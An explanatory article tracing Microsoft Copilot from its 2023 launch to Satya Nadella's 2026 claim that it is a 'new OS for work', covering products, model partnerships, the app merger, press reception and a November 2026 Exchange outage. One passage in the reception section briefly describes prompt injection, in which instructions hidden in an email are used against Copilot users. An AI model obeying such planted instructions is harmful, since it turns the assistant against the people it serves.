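# Microsoft Copilot as the "new OS for work": Satya Nadella's November 2026 claim

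## Copilot before September 2026

Microsoft Copilot is an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to companies as an add-on to their office software. Microsoft also offers the public a more limited version for free. Users make requests in ordinary language, and Copilot drafts documents, summarises meetings, finds files or, in its newer forms, carries out longer pieces of office work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Copilot the new operating system for work in September 2026 and repeated the claim on 17 November at Ignite, the company's yearly conference for IT professionals, developers and partners. By then Microsoft had been selling Copilot to businesses for three years, and its executives had described it in several other ways.

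### Assistants, agents and operating systems

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook for email, Teams for meetings and messaging, and file storage and sharing. Businesses pay per seat, usually one for each employee, and they tend to keep much of their written work there. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot, draws on that work. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that advises on Microsoft's products and licences, described it as a tool that coordinates large language models (AI systems that generate text), a customer's own content and the Microsoft 365 programs.

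In December 2023, Rajesh Jha, who then ran both Office and Windows, explained to investors how Copilot connects the model to a customer's content. Microsoft published the transcript as *Barclays Global TMT Conference* (2023). When customers ran Office on their own servers, each product stored its data separately. Moving to Microsoft's cloud let the company bring this data together in the Microsoft Graph, which holds people's mail, calendars and documents and records who may see them. When a user makes a request, Copilot looks up relevant items the user is allowed to open and passes them to the model with the request. Engineers call this grounding, because it bases the answer on the customer's own material and less on what the model learned in training.

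At its 2025 developer conference, Microsoft distinguished chat assistants, which answer people's questions, from agents, which execute tasks people assign them, in remarks reprinted in CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025). If a manager wants to chase late suppliers, for example, a chat assistant can list them and perhaps draft a letter. An agent would look up the orders, send each supplier a message and note the replies, possibly stopping for approval on the way. To do this, it needs tools, meaning access to other programs, and permission to act in them. An agent's mistake can therefore reach a customer or a database before anyone has reviewed it.

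An operating system, such as Windows or Apple's macOS, is the software that runs a computer. It starts programs, stores files, enforces permissions and divides the processor, memory and other resources among running programs. Jha gave his investors a simpler definition, in which the operating system hides the hardware and lets a person get to an application. He called this "a very basic job" and expected it to change, with the boundaries between the Windows desktop, search, the browser and Copilot starting to blur. An assistant that opens the right program on request already does part of the job Jha described. The fuller definition is harder for Copilot to meet, because it runs on Windows, macOS or a phone's system and relies on them to manage the machine.

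### A helper inside Office, 2023

Microsoft released Copilot for large businesses on 1 November 2023, after a private trial that began in June. Microsoft (2023) promised help inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, plus a chat window that searched a user's emails, meetings and documents as well as the web. Tens of thousands of people had already used it in an early-access programme at companies including Visa and General Motors.

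Copilot cost $30 per user per month on top of a company's existing licence. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 365 Copilot at GA* (2023), it was not included in E3 and E5, Microsoft's subscriptions for larger organisations. Directions on Microsoft added that customers had to buy at least 300 seats on a yearly commitment, with no free trial and, as far as the firm could tell, no volume discount. The smallest order therefore cost $108,000 a year.

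Microsoft hoped Copilot would remove drudgery. AI had played a minor role in Office for years, checking spelling or completing words as people wrote. Jha argued that large language models reversed the roles, since the software could now write the first draft or summary and the person could edit it. Microsoft took the design from GitHub Copilot, its earlier assistant for programmers, which proposes code for the programmer to accept or reject. Jha acknowledged that the AI got some things wrong, and partly for that reason he insisted that Copilot was "not an autopilot". It worked with the user's permissions and in the user's context, and a person approved the result.

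He also had figures from Microsoft's own surveys, in which about 70% of users at early-access companies said Copilot made them more productive. These companies had been keen to take part, and the surveys recorded how users felt. The results are decent evidence that early users liked the tool, but rather weak evidence of how much time it saved them.

IT departments had to check Copilot against their security and compliance rules, and they wanted proof of a return on their investment. Some liked meeting summaries but refused to keep transcripts of every meeting, so Microsoft changed Copilot to work without keeping a transcript after the meeting. Employees had to learn how to write useful requests. Jha advised customers to give Copilot to a whole department at once rather than to a few scattered employees, because a group could then rearrange its work around the tool. He gave the example of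 a service department whose staff worked on day-long incidents in four-hour shifts. Staff joining an incident could ask Copilot for a summary, so the department no longer needed elaborate handovers.

### "The UI for AI", 2024

A year after the launch, Nadella described a much larger role for Copilot. In his *Ignite Keynote* in Chicago on 19 November 2024, he called it "the UI for AI" (UI means user interface, the part of a system that people see and use) and said it was becoming "an organizing layer for work" (Nadella, 2024). He opened the speech by recalling that Microsoft had launched Windows 3.1 in the same conference centre 32 years earlier.

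The larger role depended on agents. Each employee would have one Copilot, which could call on thousands of agents that companies would build for themselves in Copilot Studio. IT departments would manage and secure the agents through a control system. Nadella reasoned that even an agent working on its own would sometimes need a person's attention, and would ask for it in Copilot. He told the audience that once agents can reach all the business applications a company buys from other suppliers, the idea that a worker has to go to them one at a time "just goes away."

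In a demonstration, a colleague of Nadella's played a salesperson who dealt with an order, read up on new products through an agent attached to a document site, checked a customer's background through a LinkedIn agent and got a price quotation from the assistant of the German software company SAP. She said she had prepared for the customer meeting without opening her customer database. The example was staged, with everything connected in advance, but it shows that the main idea behind the 2026 claim, one place from which a person reaches all the programs, was already in the 2024 speech. Nadella called that place an interface, which is more modest than an operating system, and the files and business records stayed in the systems underneath.

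In the same speech, Nadella described a smaller attempt at automation called Copilot Actions, which he likened to the rules that sort mail in Outlook. It would repeat routine jobs such as collecting status updates from a team or compiling a weekly report. The user set up the steps once, and Copilot ran them again on request or on schedule. With the tools that arrived in 2026, the user could describe only the result, and the AI worked out the steps.

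### From one model supplier to several, 2025

Copilot's difficulties in 2025 began with the partnership that had made it possible, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion in return for exclusive access to its GPT models. *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on interviews with several of the executives involved, describes how this advantage eroded. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Nadella only minutes before the announcement. Altman returned within days, but people familiar with Nadella's thinking told Fortune that the episode left him shaken and looking for a hedge against relying on OpenAI.

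Microsoft's hedge was to build its own model. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the Google laboratory DeepMind, and the technical staff of his start-up Inflection, and put him in charge of in-house models and the consumer version of Copilot. Both efforts went poorly at first. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from training models above a certain size, and the first general language model that Suleyman's group tested publicly, in August 2025, ranked low on the leaderboards. Meanwhile, the consumer Copilot's weekly users had levelled off at about 20 million, according to press reports cited by Kahn, while ChatGPT's were growing toward 900 million.

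By early 2025 OpenAI's lead had gone too. Claude, made by its rival Anthropic, regularly topped the leaderboards, and many businesses preferred it for complex tasks. Google's Gemini was gaining ground on visual tasks. Copilot still ran only on GPT, so a company dissatisfied with its spreadsheets or slides had to wait for a better GPT or go to another supplier. Kahn writes that this exclusive dependence had become a "millstone".

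A renegotiated agreement loosened Microsoft's ties with OpenAI. Microsoft took a 27% stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI could now buy computing from other cloud companies, and Microsoft could work with other model developers and train large models itself. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, reported that Claude would be available across the whole Copilot family. Microsoft (2025) announced that people using Agent Mode in Excel, which has Copilot build and revise a workbook step by step, could choose between Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models.

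Microsoft was betting that if AI models become interchangeable, the profit will go to whoever owns the software around them (the documents, the security systems, and the tools for building and monitoring agents). Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, told Fortune that companies would not replace all that software whenever a new model came out. But the model developers can build such software too. OpenAI launched an enterprise platform in February 2026, and Anthropic began to offer managed agents. Kahn treats this competition as a possible flaw in the whole strategy. Tal Liani, an analyst at Bank of America, thought that the model developers were unlikely to match Microsoft's full range, and that Copilot did not need to be the best if it was good enough and came bundled with Microsoft's other products.

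Nadella did not appear at Ignite in San Francisco in November 2025, as TechTarget's *Microsoft Ignite conference coverage* (2025) noted. He had passed many of his commercial duties to Althoff that autumn so that he could concentrate on AI products. Althoff gave the opening keynote, and Ryan Roslansky, the head of Microsoft-owned LinkedIn, presented Copilot. In *Opening Keynote*, Althoff and Roslansky (2025) described Copilot as a "window into the world of agents", a front end for them, and an orchestrator that puts them to work.

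The first two restate what Nadella had said in Chicago. Orchestration goes further, since an orchestrator decides which agent does what. Microsoft also named two supporting products that week, both somewhat like parts of an operating system. Work IQ finds relevant company data for Copilot and its agents. Agent 365 keeps a register of a company's agents and limits what each may open. It was available only through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program.

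Microsoft already had an Office Agent and Agent Modes inside the individual programs, and it now had dedicated agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that worked from the chat window, so customers could easily lose track. Foley, who edits the publications of Directions on Microsoft and has covered the company for decades, asked Microsoft to explain the difference and had received no reply when she published. She also reported that in November 2025 Microsoft was turning Windows 11 into an "agentic OS", with agents on the taskbar and an isolated workspace for them, and that many long-standing Windows users objected.

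### Agents of Microsoft's own, January to March 2026

Competition from Anthropic pushed Microsoft to move faster. Claude Code, released in 2025, could write whole programs from a description. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that could operate other software, including Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint, and finish tasks in it unaided. Investors began to ask why a business with such an agent would keep paying for conventional software, or for the AI that software companies sold alongside it. The resulting sell-off took $357 billion from Microsoft's market value in one day. At the time, fewer than one in twenty Microsoft 365 customers were paying for Copilot.

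In the middle of that January, a team at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond was hurrying to finish a personal assistant that could book flights, answer emails and find a plumber. The engineers knew they were behind competitors who were building similar products. Kahn reports that Nadella came by with a laptop to show them Chain of Debate, a program for directing several AI agents at once that he had built himself with an AI coding tool. Microsoft later based a Copilot feature, the model council, on it. The team's assistant, Copilot Tasks, came out in late February. Microsoft had already tried to turn the consumer Copilot into this kind of assistant with a large upgrade in 2025, but the upgrade had failed to restart Copilot's growth.

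For businesses, the counterpart was Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft launched in March. A user describes a piece of work, and Cowork plans and carries it out across Microsoft 365. It began as an adaptation of Anthropic's Cowork. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, published in June 2026, interviewer Ben Thompson said that Anthropic's product ran on the user's own PC, while Microsoft's ran in the cloud, under the permissions and controls that a company's IT department had already set. Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou told Fortune that his colleagues had built Tasks and Cowork in a matter of weeks.

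It was less clear how much Cowork still depended on a single supplier. Thompson told Nadella that the product seemed tied to Anthropic's models. Nadella replied that the models were interchangeable and that the Cowork he was using already ran mostly on GPT. Thompson conceded the point in conversation but later checked, and Stratechery printed a note that Microsoft's own documentation still described Cowork as using Anthropic's models. The two statements could both be true if Nadella was using an internal version ahead of the public one, but according to the documentation in June, customers did not yet have the choice of models he described.

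On 17 March Nadella and Suleyman told employees, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, that the consumer and business Copilot teams would become one. The separate teams had built versions that drew on different data and looked different on the screen. Althoff admitted to Fortune that giving them the same name had confused customers, and joked that having more than one copilot was worse than having none. Andreou took charge of the Copilot experience for both consumers and businesses, and reported directly to Nadella. Roslansky, Charles Lamanna and Perry Clarke would lead the Microsoft 365 programs and the platform underneath Copilot, and Suleyman would concentrate on building models.

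Nadella's stated aim was to move from "a collection of great products to a truly integrated system". He wrote that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks, which cut across the boundaries between programs. Lamanna later described the technical goal to Fortune as "one backend, one brain" for both home and work. The change also settled who was responsible for a consumer product that had stalled. Kahn wrote that Suleyman had been stripped of that responsibility, and Microsoft answered that he had taken an active part in the restructuring. Suleyman also told staff that he had been working on the unification for some time, but his memo was released to the public, and an executive would be unlikely to contradict the company there.

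Microsoft's second correction, in April, reduced what customers got without paying extra. Every Microsoft 365 subscriber had access to a basic version, Copilot Chat, at no extra cost, and in November 2025 Microsoft had announced that it would soon add Agent Mode in the Office programs to this version. But from 15 April 2026, according to a notice to administrators quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 is paywalling most of Copilot in Office apps*, Copilot Chat users would lose Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote unless their employer bought the full licence. Microsoft's stated reason was the quality of the experience. Althoff's remarks to Fortune suggest a commercial reason as well. He said "we got that wrong" about rewarding sales staff for pushing the free version along with the paid one, when only the paid one delivered what businesses wanted.

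### The promised super app and the August merger

By its Build developer conference on 2 June 2026, Microsoft had a chat assistant, Cowork, GitHub Copilot for programmers and a new always-on agent, Scout, which it had just released to customers in the Frontier program. Nadella told Thompson that week that he saw chat, Cowork and the always-on agents as successive forms of the same thing, but customers still encountered them as separate products. He planned to fix this with a "super app", a single application that houses several services. Foley (2026), in *No Copilot Super App at Microsoft Build but plenty of agentic fodder*, quoted his promise on stage: "So you're going to have Chat, Cowork, and Code all in Copilot". The app was to come in the summer. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft seeks to be AI’s center of gravity again*, reported that it would also include a function called Autopilot, that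 Scout would connect to this function, and that Andreou was leading the project.

Coding was prominent in the plan because Microsoft had lost its lead there. GitHub Copilot was an early success, completing lines of code as a programmer typed, but the start-up Cursor overtook it, and Claude Code then overtook Cursor. In his talk with Stratechery, Nadella credited Anthropic with bringing both a model and a different method, the agent loop, in which the AI keeps working on a program through many steps instead of suggesting the next line. The super app would give this ability to office workers who do not program, and draw them to Microsoft before they got used to Claude or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

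Microsoft did not show the app during the three-hour keynote at Build, although rumours and leaked screenshots had led some people to expect a demonstration. Foley guessed that it might not have been stable enough to show. She thought the idea was sensible but was more worried about how quickly Microsoft was moving from pilots to finished products, because large organisations have demanding requirements for security, compliance and data location. She also noted that Microsoft had first presented its various Copilots as a single product, then conceded that they were separate but related, and was now moving back towards a single product.

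Microsoft began by merging its existing Copilot apps. At the beginning of July, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Merges Enterprise and Consumer Copilot Apps* (2026) relayed reports that Microsoft would combine the consumer Copilot app with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app and drop unwanted features. The merger started in the week of 13 August with a small group of users. In *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, Herrera (2026) called it the start of a process that would end in the super app. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the web and mobile versions would change from mid-August and the Windows and Mac versions from mid-September. The combined product was named Microsoft Copilot.

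Two almost identical Copilot icons could sit side by side on a Windows taskbar. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) called the arrangement "silly, confusing and annoying" and said there should have been a single app from the start. Users can now sign in to one app with a personal account, a work account or both, and switch between them. The accounts remain separate, and Microsoft assured customers that data would not flow between them and that an employer's security and compliance rules would still apply to work accounts.

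Those assurances cover what the software does, but a mistake by an employee is more likely. Office Watch warned that having both accounts in the same window made it easier for an employee to paste company material into a personal chat. As a safeguard, Microsoft gave each account a different background colour and put a "Work" label beneath the user's name. Administrators could also add a company footer to the work side or block personal accounts from the app. If a company had set a policy to keep the old consumer Copilot app out of Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen, that policy would not automatically carry over to the new app.

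Consumers bore most of the losses. From 18 August Microsoft began to retire three features of their app:

- Group Chat, in which several people talked with Copilot together. Old group conversations survived as one-to-one chats, without the prompts and images that other members had contributed.
- Podcasts, which produced audio programmes. Users had to download any that they wanted to keep.
- Deep Research, which wrote long reports. Its retirement applied to the consumer app.

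Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* that Microsoft also removed Mico, an animated character it had added to Copilot's voice mode the year before. But people who had the Microsoft 365 Copilot app without a subscription now got Copilot chat for free, and former users of the consumer app could open Word, Excel and Outlook files from the chat window. Office Watch suspected that Microsoft was also merging the apps to cut its costs and get more money from customers. It noted that files from the old consumer app moved into OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, where extra space requires a paid subscription.

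For most people at work, the August change brought only a new icon, a shorter name and a new web address. Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook did not change. The new desktop program looked to Office Watch like the Copilot web page in a separately installed wrapper. Microsoft said only that the program's revised architecture would support later improvements. Microsoft also postponed the automatic redirect to the new address to give customers more time to prepare. On 2 September the merged app had not yet reached most Windows and Mac users, and the super app that Nadella had promised for the summer was due "later in the year".

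## September 2026: the redesigned app and the first "new OS for work" claim

Three weeks later, on 25 September 2026, Microsoft announced the super app. In a post on X, which Constantin (2026) quoted in *'A new OS for work'*, Nadella called Copilot "a new OS for work", a description he would repeat at Ignite. He wrote that Microsoft was "building" it to cover "every model, every form factor, and every task", so in September the phrase described an aim.

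"Every model" meant that Copilot would no longer depend on one AI developer, a change that had begun a year earlier. *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’* (Parekh, 2026) retells an account from The Information, a technology news site. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna proposed to Nadella that Microsoft pay Anthropic for better models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna recalled. By October 2026 he was running both Office and Copilot. He compared Copilot to Costco, the American warehouse chain, because it now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself.

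A form factor is a type of device, such as a phone or a laptop. Windows runs on certain types of device, whereas Nadella described a layer that stays the same while the devices and AI models underneath it change. His description resembles the simple definition Jha gave investors in 2023, except that Nadella's layer would hide the choice of model as well as the hardware.

### The launch and its promised dates

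Microsoft had shown the app to corporate customers on 23 September at its Redmond headquarters, where Nadella presented it with Andreou and Lamanna. *Microsoft quiere convertir a Copilot en un sistema operativo con Office* (Miranda, 2026) summarises a report by The Verge that Nadella also called Copilot the operating system for work at a private event for executives from Microsoft's most important business customers. This was probably the Redmond event, in which case those customers heard the phrase two days before the public did.

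Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, publicly announced the redesigned app in a blog post. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the post at length. The app has three main sections. In Home, people chat with Copilot, hand longer tasks to Cowork and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Code builds small applications from a description in plain language. Autopilot, the new name for Scout, is an agent that keeps working towards a goal while its user is away.

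Microsoft planned to release the parts at different times. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) lists most of the dates for CRN's readers, many of whom resell and install Microsoft's products.

| Part of Copilot | Promised stage | Promised date |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Frontier program | "In the coming weeks" |
| Today, an overview of messages, meetings and tasks | Private preview | October |
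| Code | Frontier program | End of September |
| Code | Broad availability | "In the coming weeks" |
| Code, for Microsoft 365 Premium and Pro subscribers | Preview | Later in 2026 |
| Autopilot | Private preview | End of September |
| Automatic choice between Chat, Cowork and Code | Release | "Soon" |
| Work IQ's link to sales and support records in Dynamics 365 | Public preview | 30 September |
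| A single registry of plug-ins | General availability | End of September |

On the day of the announcement, Home and Code had not yet reached even the early-access customers. Microsoft's releases that day were less visible. Fabric IQ, which gives Copilot access to data from a company's analytics tools, became generally available in Chat and Cowork. A hosting service for applications that people build with Copilot entered public preview.

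*Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft had set no date for the general availability of most of the new features. In his post, Spataro nevertheless promised "broad availability" of Code within weeks. Microsoft may use that term for something short of general availability, a difference that would matter to an IT department planning a rollout.

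### From a chatbot for everyone to a product for work

On the July earnings call, quoted by Cloud Wars, Nadella promised "one super app spanning both consumer and commercial experiences". By September Microsoft was presenting the app mainly as a tool for work. Herrera said Microsoft had put resources into winning both consumers and businesses, and had now "returned to basics" by aiming its most capable technology at business customers.

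Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was abandoning the race to build a personal chatbot. Gestión's *Microsoft cambia el rumbo de Copilot y se enfoca en el trabajo* (2026), a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, describes a single product for corporate customers and a consumer market left to OpenAI, Google and, more recently, Meta. In Israel, Kahan (2026), in *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים* ("Microsoft gives up"), wrote that the business product would absorb the consumer version and that the company was retreating to its familiar field of Word, Excel and the workplace. *Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels*, from the French site Developpez.com, describes an official withdrawal and an exclusive focus on business.

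"Exclusive" is too strong, because people can still sign in with a personal account, the app has a free version, and Microsoft plans to offer Code to some individual subscribers. But the rest of the description fits what Microsoft had done since the spring. It had cut several features from the consumer app in August, and the new sections are for briefings, budgets and project follow-up. Microsoft kept its individual users but stopped trying to make Copilot an everyday companion that competed with ChatGPT.

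Microsoft wanted to drop the name Scout for its always-on agent because Yahoo was using it for one of its own services. According to Miranda, Microsoft considered reviving its animated character Mico for the agent, but Nadella settled on Autopilot because the name suited a professional setting better. Three years earlier, Jha had reassured investors that Copilot was "not an autopilot".

Consumer software still mattered to the design after Microsoft turned to business customers. The unified app's head of product development told Bloomberg that people expect a lot of their work software because they are used to good smartphone apps. The two older Copilots did not match each other, and Microsoft had good reason to fix that because it wanted people to spend their workday in one app.

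### The comparison with Office

Microsoft explained the purpose of the new Copilot by comparing it to Office. *Microsoft Launches Its All‑In‑One Copilot App* (Anderson, 2026) reports the company's statement that Office "defined productivity for the PC era" and that Copilot was now doing the same for work in the AI era. Nadella gave customers at the private event an example from the 1980s and early 1990s, when a company that wanted to prepare a forecast passed memos and faxes around. Excel and email replaced that routine because people could put the numbers in one file and send it to each other.

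Spataro applied the same idea to Code. He wrote that office workers have so far produced documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Code adds a fourth product, the small application built for a particular job, such as a tracker or a dashboard. He expects building one to become as basic a skill as writing a memo, but he is a marketing executive and made the forecast before customers had the tool.

The comparison makes Microsoft's ambition clearer than the term "operating system" does. Office is a set of applications, and in the PC era it ran on the Windows operating system. Annie Pearl, the corporate vice president responsible for Copilot, also described it in terms of applications, telling Fortune, "We do want this to become an all-in-one productivity suite." She also described a platform where people can ask questions, delegate complicated work, build software and automate tasks through a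 personal agent. Pearl's description is easier to check than Nadella's because a customer can see whether the app does those four things.

Shortly before Nadella spoke of a new operating system for work, Microsoft also separated its workplace software from Windows in its financial reporting. On 3 September MSFT Unboxed, the site that published Anderson's article, reported that the company had put Microsoft 365 and its Azure cloud business in a segment called Agents and Infra. Windows licences for PC makers, which make up most Windows sales, went into Devices and Consumer, along with Xbox and search.

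### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI had introduced its own super app in July, when Microsoft had only promised one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling more to businesses. *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (Bishop, 2026) presented the launch as an attempt to compete with them and get more people to use Copilot. Anthropic also supplied models for Copilot, even though it was competing with Microsoft for the same customers.

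According to Herrera, Nadella wants the new app to win subscriptions and to keep AI competitors from sidelining Microsoft's lucrative office software. The second aim addresses the fear behind January's sell-off. If an accountant can ask Claude or ChatGPT for a budget and receive a finished workbook, Excel may become little more than a file format. Microsoft hopes that building Word, Excel and PowerPoint into Copilot will lead employees to both request and finish such work in its own app.

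The redesigned app started with a large group of paying customers. In July, Nadella said Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats (Fortune, 2026). The same week, The Next Web (2026) observed that few people were paying for Copilot despite all of Microsoft's promotion. Both could be right, because 30 million seats is a small share of Microsoft 365's total users.

Google competes with Microsoft for consumers with Gemini and for workplaces with its own office software. Herrera reported early success for Meta's new consumer app, Muse, which lets people create a personal agent to order food or go through bank statements. A year earlier, Microsoft had wanted the consumer Copilot to become this kind of assistant, but it had decided to concentrate on its existing software customers by the time Meta was gaining users with Muse.

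### Reception in September and October

The first favourable verdicts appeared before customers could try the new sections. Fortune, GeekWire and Windows Central all published at 8 a.m. Eastern time on 25 September, which suggests that Microsoft had briefed them in advance. In *The AI built for work*, published by Windows Central, Rubino (2026) called the new Copilot a strategic reset and a major shift in how Microsoft wanted AI to work across Windows. Microsoft's change of direction since March supports the description of a reset. Rubino also claimed in his headline that the shift "changes everything for Windows users", but in September people had very little experience of the new Copilot by which to judge that.

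Udinmwen (2026) wrote in TechRadar's *Microsoft just gave Copilot a serious upgrade* that Microsoft was turning Copilot from an assistant into a persistent workplace agent, and making "surprisingly big bets" in the process. Persistence is mainly a feature of Autopilot, the section Microsoft was testing with the fewest customers.

Rob Quickenden, who blogs about Microsoft technology, admitted that Microsoft loves a new name and logo, but in *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (2026) he judged the redesign to be "far far more than a new brand". His reasons were that one app replaced the separate consumer and business versions and brought together functions that had been scattered across tabs. He also listed openings in managed services, AI governance and cost control. Microsoft's partners sell these services, so they had their own reasons to welcome the launch. Nicole Dezen, Microsoft's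 chief partner officer, told them that the opportunity extended "well beyond the product experience".

One partner had seen some demand for agents before the new app arrived. Chris Regan, who runs the New Jersey reseller B&R Business Solutions, told Millward that most of his customers still used only the computing included in their licences, but a growing number were paying extra for agents and other advanced work. He had set spending limits for them. Some employees, including people he "would have never expected in a million years" to use such tools, reached their limit a week into the month and kept asking for more. This is one reseller's experience with earlier products, but it suggests that interest in agents had spread beyond technical staff.

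The new label convinced fewer people. TweakTown's *Microsoft overhauls Copilot once again* (2026) remarked that, for now, Copilot "just looks like any other application". Microsoft's own picture of Home, which Anderson printed, fits that description, with a menu down the left side, a greeting and a text box with buttons for Chat and Cowork. A new look would not make Copilot an operating system, and users can't see some of what an operating system does. But in September, Microsoft was asking people to accept the term before they could examine the software behind the interface.

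Miranda worried that the phrase might make people think Microsoft would replace Windows with a version of Copilot. The worry had some basis. TechSpot's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents* recalled Project Aion, a leaked Microsoft experiment with a separate operating system built around Copilot. Users would have operated programs and created documents by talking to Copilot instead of controlling the programs directly. Microsoft had apparently shelved the project, but TechSpot thought a video of the new app closely resembled parts of it.

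TechSpot also doubted that the new features would last. Microsoft had just dropped its Copilot+ PC brand for computers with AI hardware after conceding that consumers did not care about "AI PCs". TechSpot asked whether Home, Code and Autopilot might join other abandoned AI projects, among which it counted Recall. Recall is a weak example, since companies still had to set policies for it in August. The wider doubt is fair, because Microsoft had changed how it described Copilot almost every year since 2023.

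Two weeks after the launch, Microsoft also promoted Windows as a place for AI agents. At an event in San Francisco on 7 October, Nadella showed how Windows would house agents and run many of their tasks on the user's own computer instead of in the cloud, where Copilot runs Cowork and Autopilot (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined him. Running agents locally means dividing the computer's memory and processors among them. Windows would therefore do much of the traditional work of an operating system, although Nadella had given that name to Copilot two weeks earlier.

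Some critics doubted the product more than its name. Miranda noted that Copilot's $30 monthly subscription had not excited businesses and that many companies were wary of letting agents act freely. The Next Web had raised related objections in July, when the super app was still a plan. It said Office users were already tired of Copilot and had protested about a floating button until Microsoft let them hide it. Putting consumer and business tools in one app could annoy them further. The site also warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as an email. Attackers had already used this method against Copilot users, and a single flaw could do more damage in an app that also writes code and runs agents.

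Microsoft executives addressed some of these points. Pearl acknowledged that Code was at an early stage and told Herrera it would become more powerful. Constantin quoted Andreou as conceding that the autonomy that makes a long-running agent impressive also makes it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". Microsoft planned to test Autopilot under tighter restrictions than the other sections, and to base a wider release on testers' ratings of the new tools.

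## 17 November 2026: what Nadella said at Ignite

Nadella gave the opening keynote of Ignite 2026 on Tuesday 17 November at the Chase Center in San Francisco. He began with the Microsoft 365 failure that had affected customers around the world five days earlier. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, quotes him as calling the failure a reminder of how much digital infrastructure matters to "the dial tone of the world". Nadella added that Microsoft took its customers' trust seriously and said, "I know we have work to do."

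Press accounts of the passage differ by a word. Millward quotes Nadella as taking the responsibility "seriously", while Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, quotes "extremely seriously". The longer version matches a statement that a Microsoft spokesperson emailed to CRN on 13 November, which *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) quotes. More importantly, Constantin calls the passage an apology, while Millward writes only that Nadella acknowledged the outage. In the words they quote, he accepts responsibility but does not say he is sorry. The spokesperson had already told CRN that the company was "deeply sorry for the disruption".

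### The outage of 12 and 13 November

The outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, during the morning in the United States, and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report, the company declared the incident resolved early on Saturday, after clearing a backlog of delayed email. The outage affected customers in 74 countries, some for only part of its duration. Tony Redmond, who writes for Microsoft 365 administrators, reported in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) that he got his email back after nearly 18 hours. He ranked the outage among the biggest and most public in the service's history.

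Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, was affected most, and most of its users could not open their mailboxes in Outlook on a computer, a phone or the web. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated three days after the keynote, lists 13 other affected services, including Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The outage affected Copilot shortly before Nadella called it an "operating system".

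The fault lay in the gateway servers, which receive connections from Outlook and other programs and pass them on. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's July update to these servers introduced a defect called lock contention. Parts of a program that need the same data take turns by holding a lock. If too many are waiting, the server uses up its processor and memory on the queue. The problem is worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores and can run more parts at once. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the tests missed the defect.

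The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity, Teams had shifted its traffic onto them, and North American use was at its daily peak. In its preliminary report, given to customers on 15 November, Microsoft had instead blamed the reduced capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, which it said had removed nearly 14%. In the final report Microsoft wrote that the servers could normally have handled all three conditions together.

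When a server froze, the system redirected its traffic to a working one, which soon froze as well. In under two hours, the failure spread to more than 80% of the servers. Kelly Yeh, who runs the Microsoft reseller Phalanx Technology Group, told CRN that failover, the automatic switch to spare equipment, should have protected customers. Here it spread the failure, because the spare servers had the same defect.

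Recovery was slow for a similar reason. Each server that came back received all the waiting traffic and failed again. Engineers usually fix a bad update by reversing the latest change, but this change was months old, so they had to write a new update that restored the earlier Windows code. Lamanna explained this in a post on X the day before the keynote.

### From Microsoft's mission to the "frontier ecosystem"

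After the outage, Nadella turned to the argument of his speech. Microsoft posted a short written version, *Building the frontier ecosystem* (Nadella, 2026), alongside the video. In it, he set two subjects for the week: how to use AI capabilities that are growing exponentially, and how to deal with the consequences. He went back to Microsoft's mission of helping every person and organisation achieve more, and said that today it means building a "frontier ecosystem".

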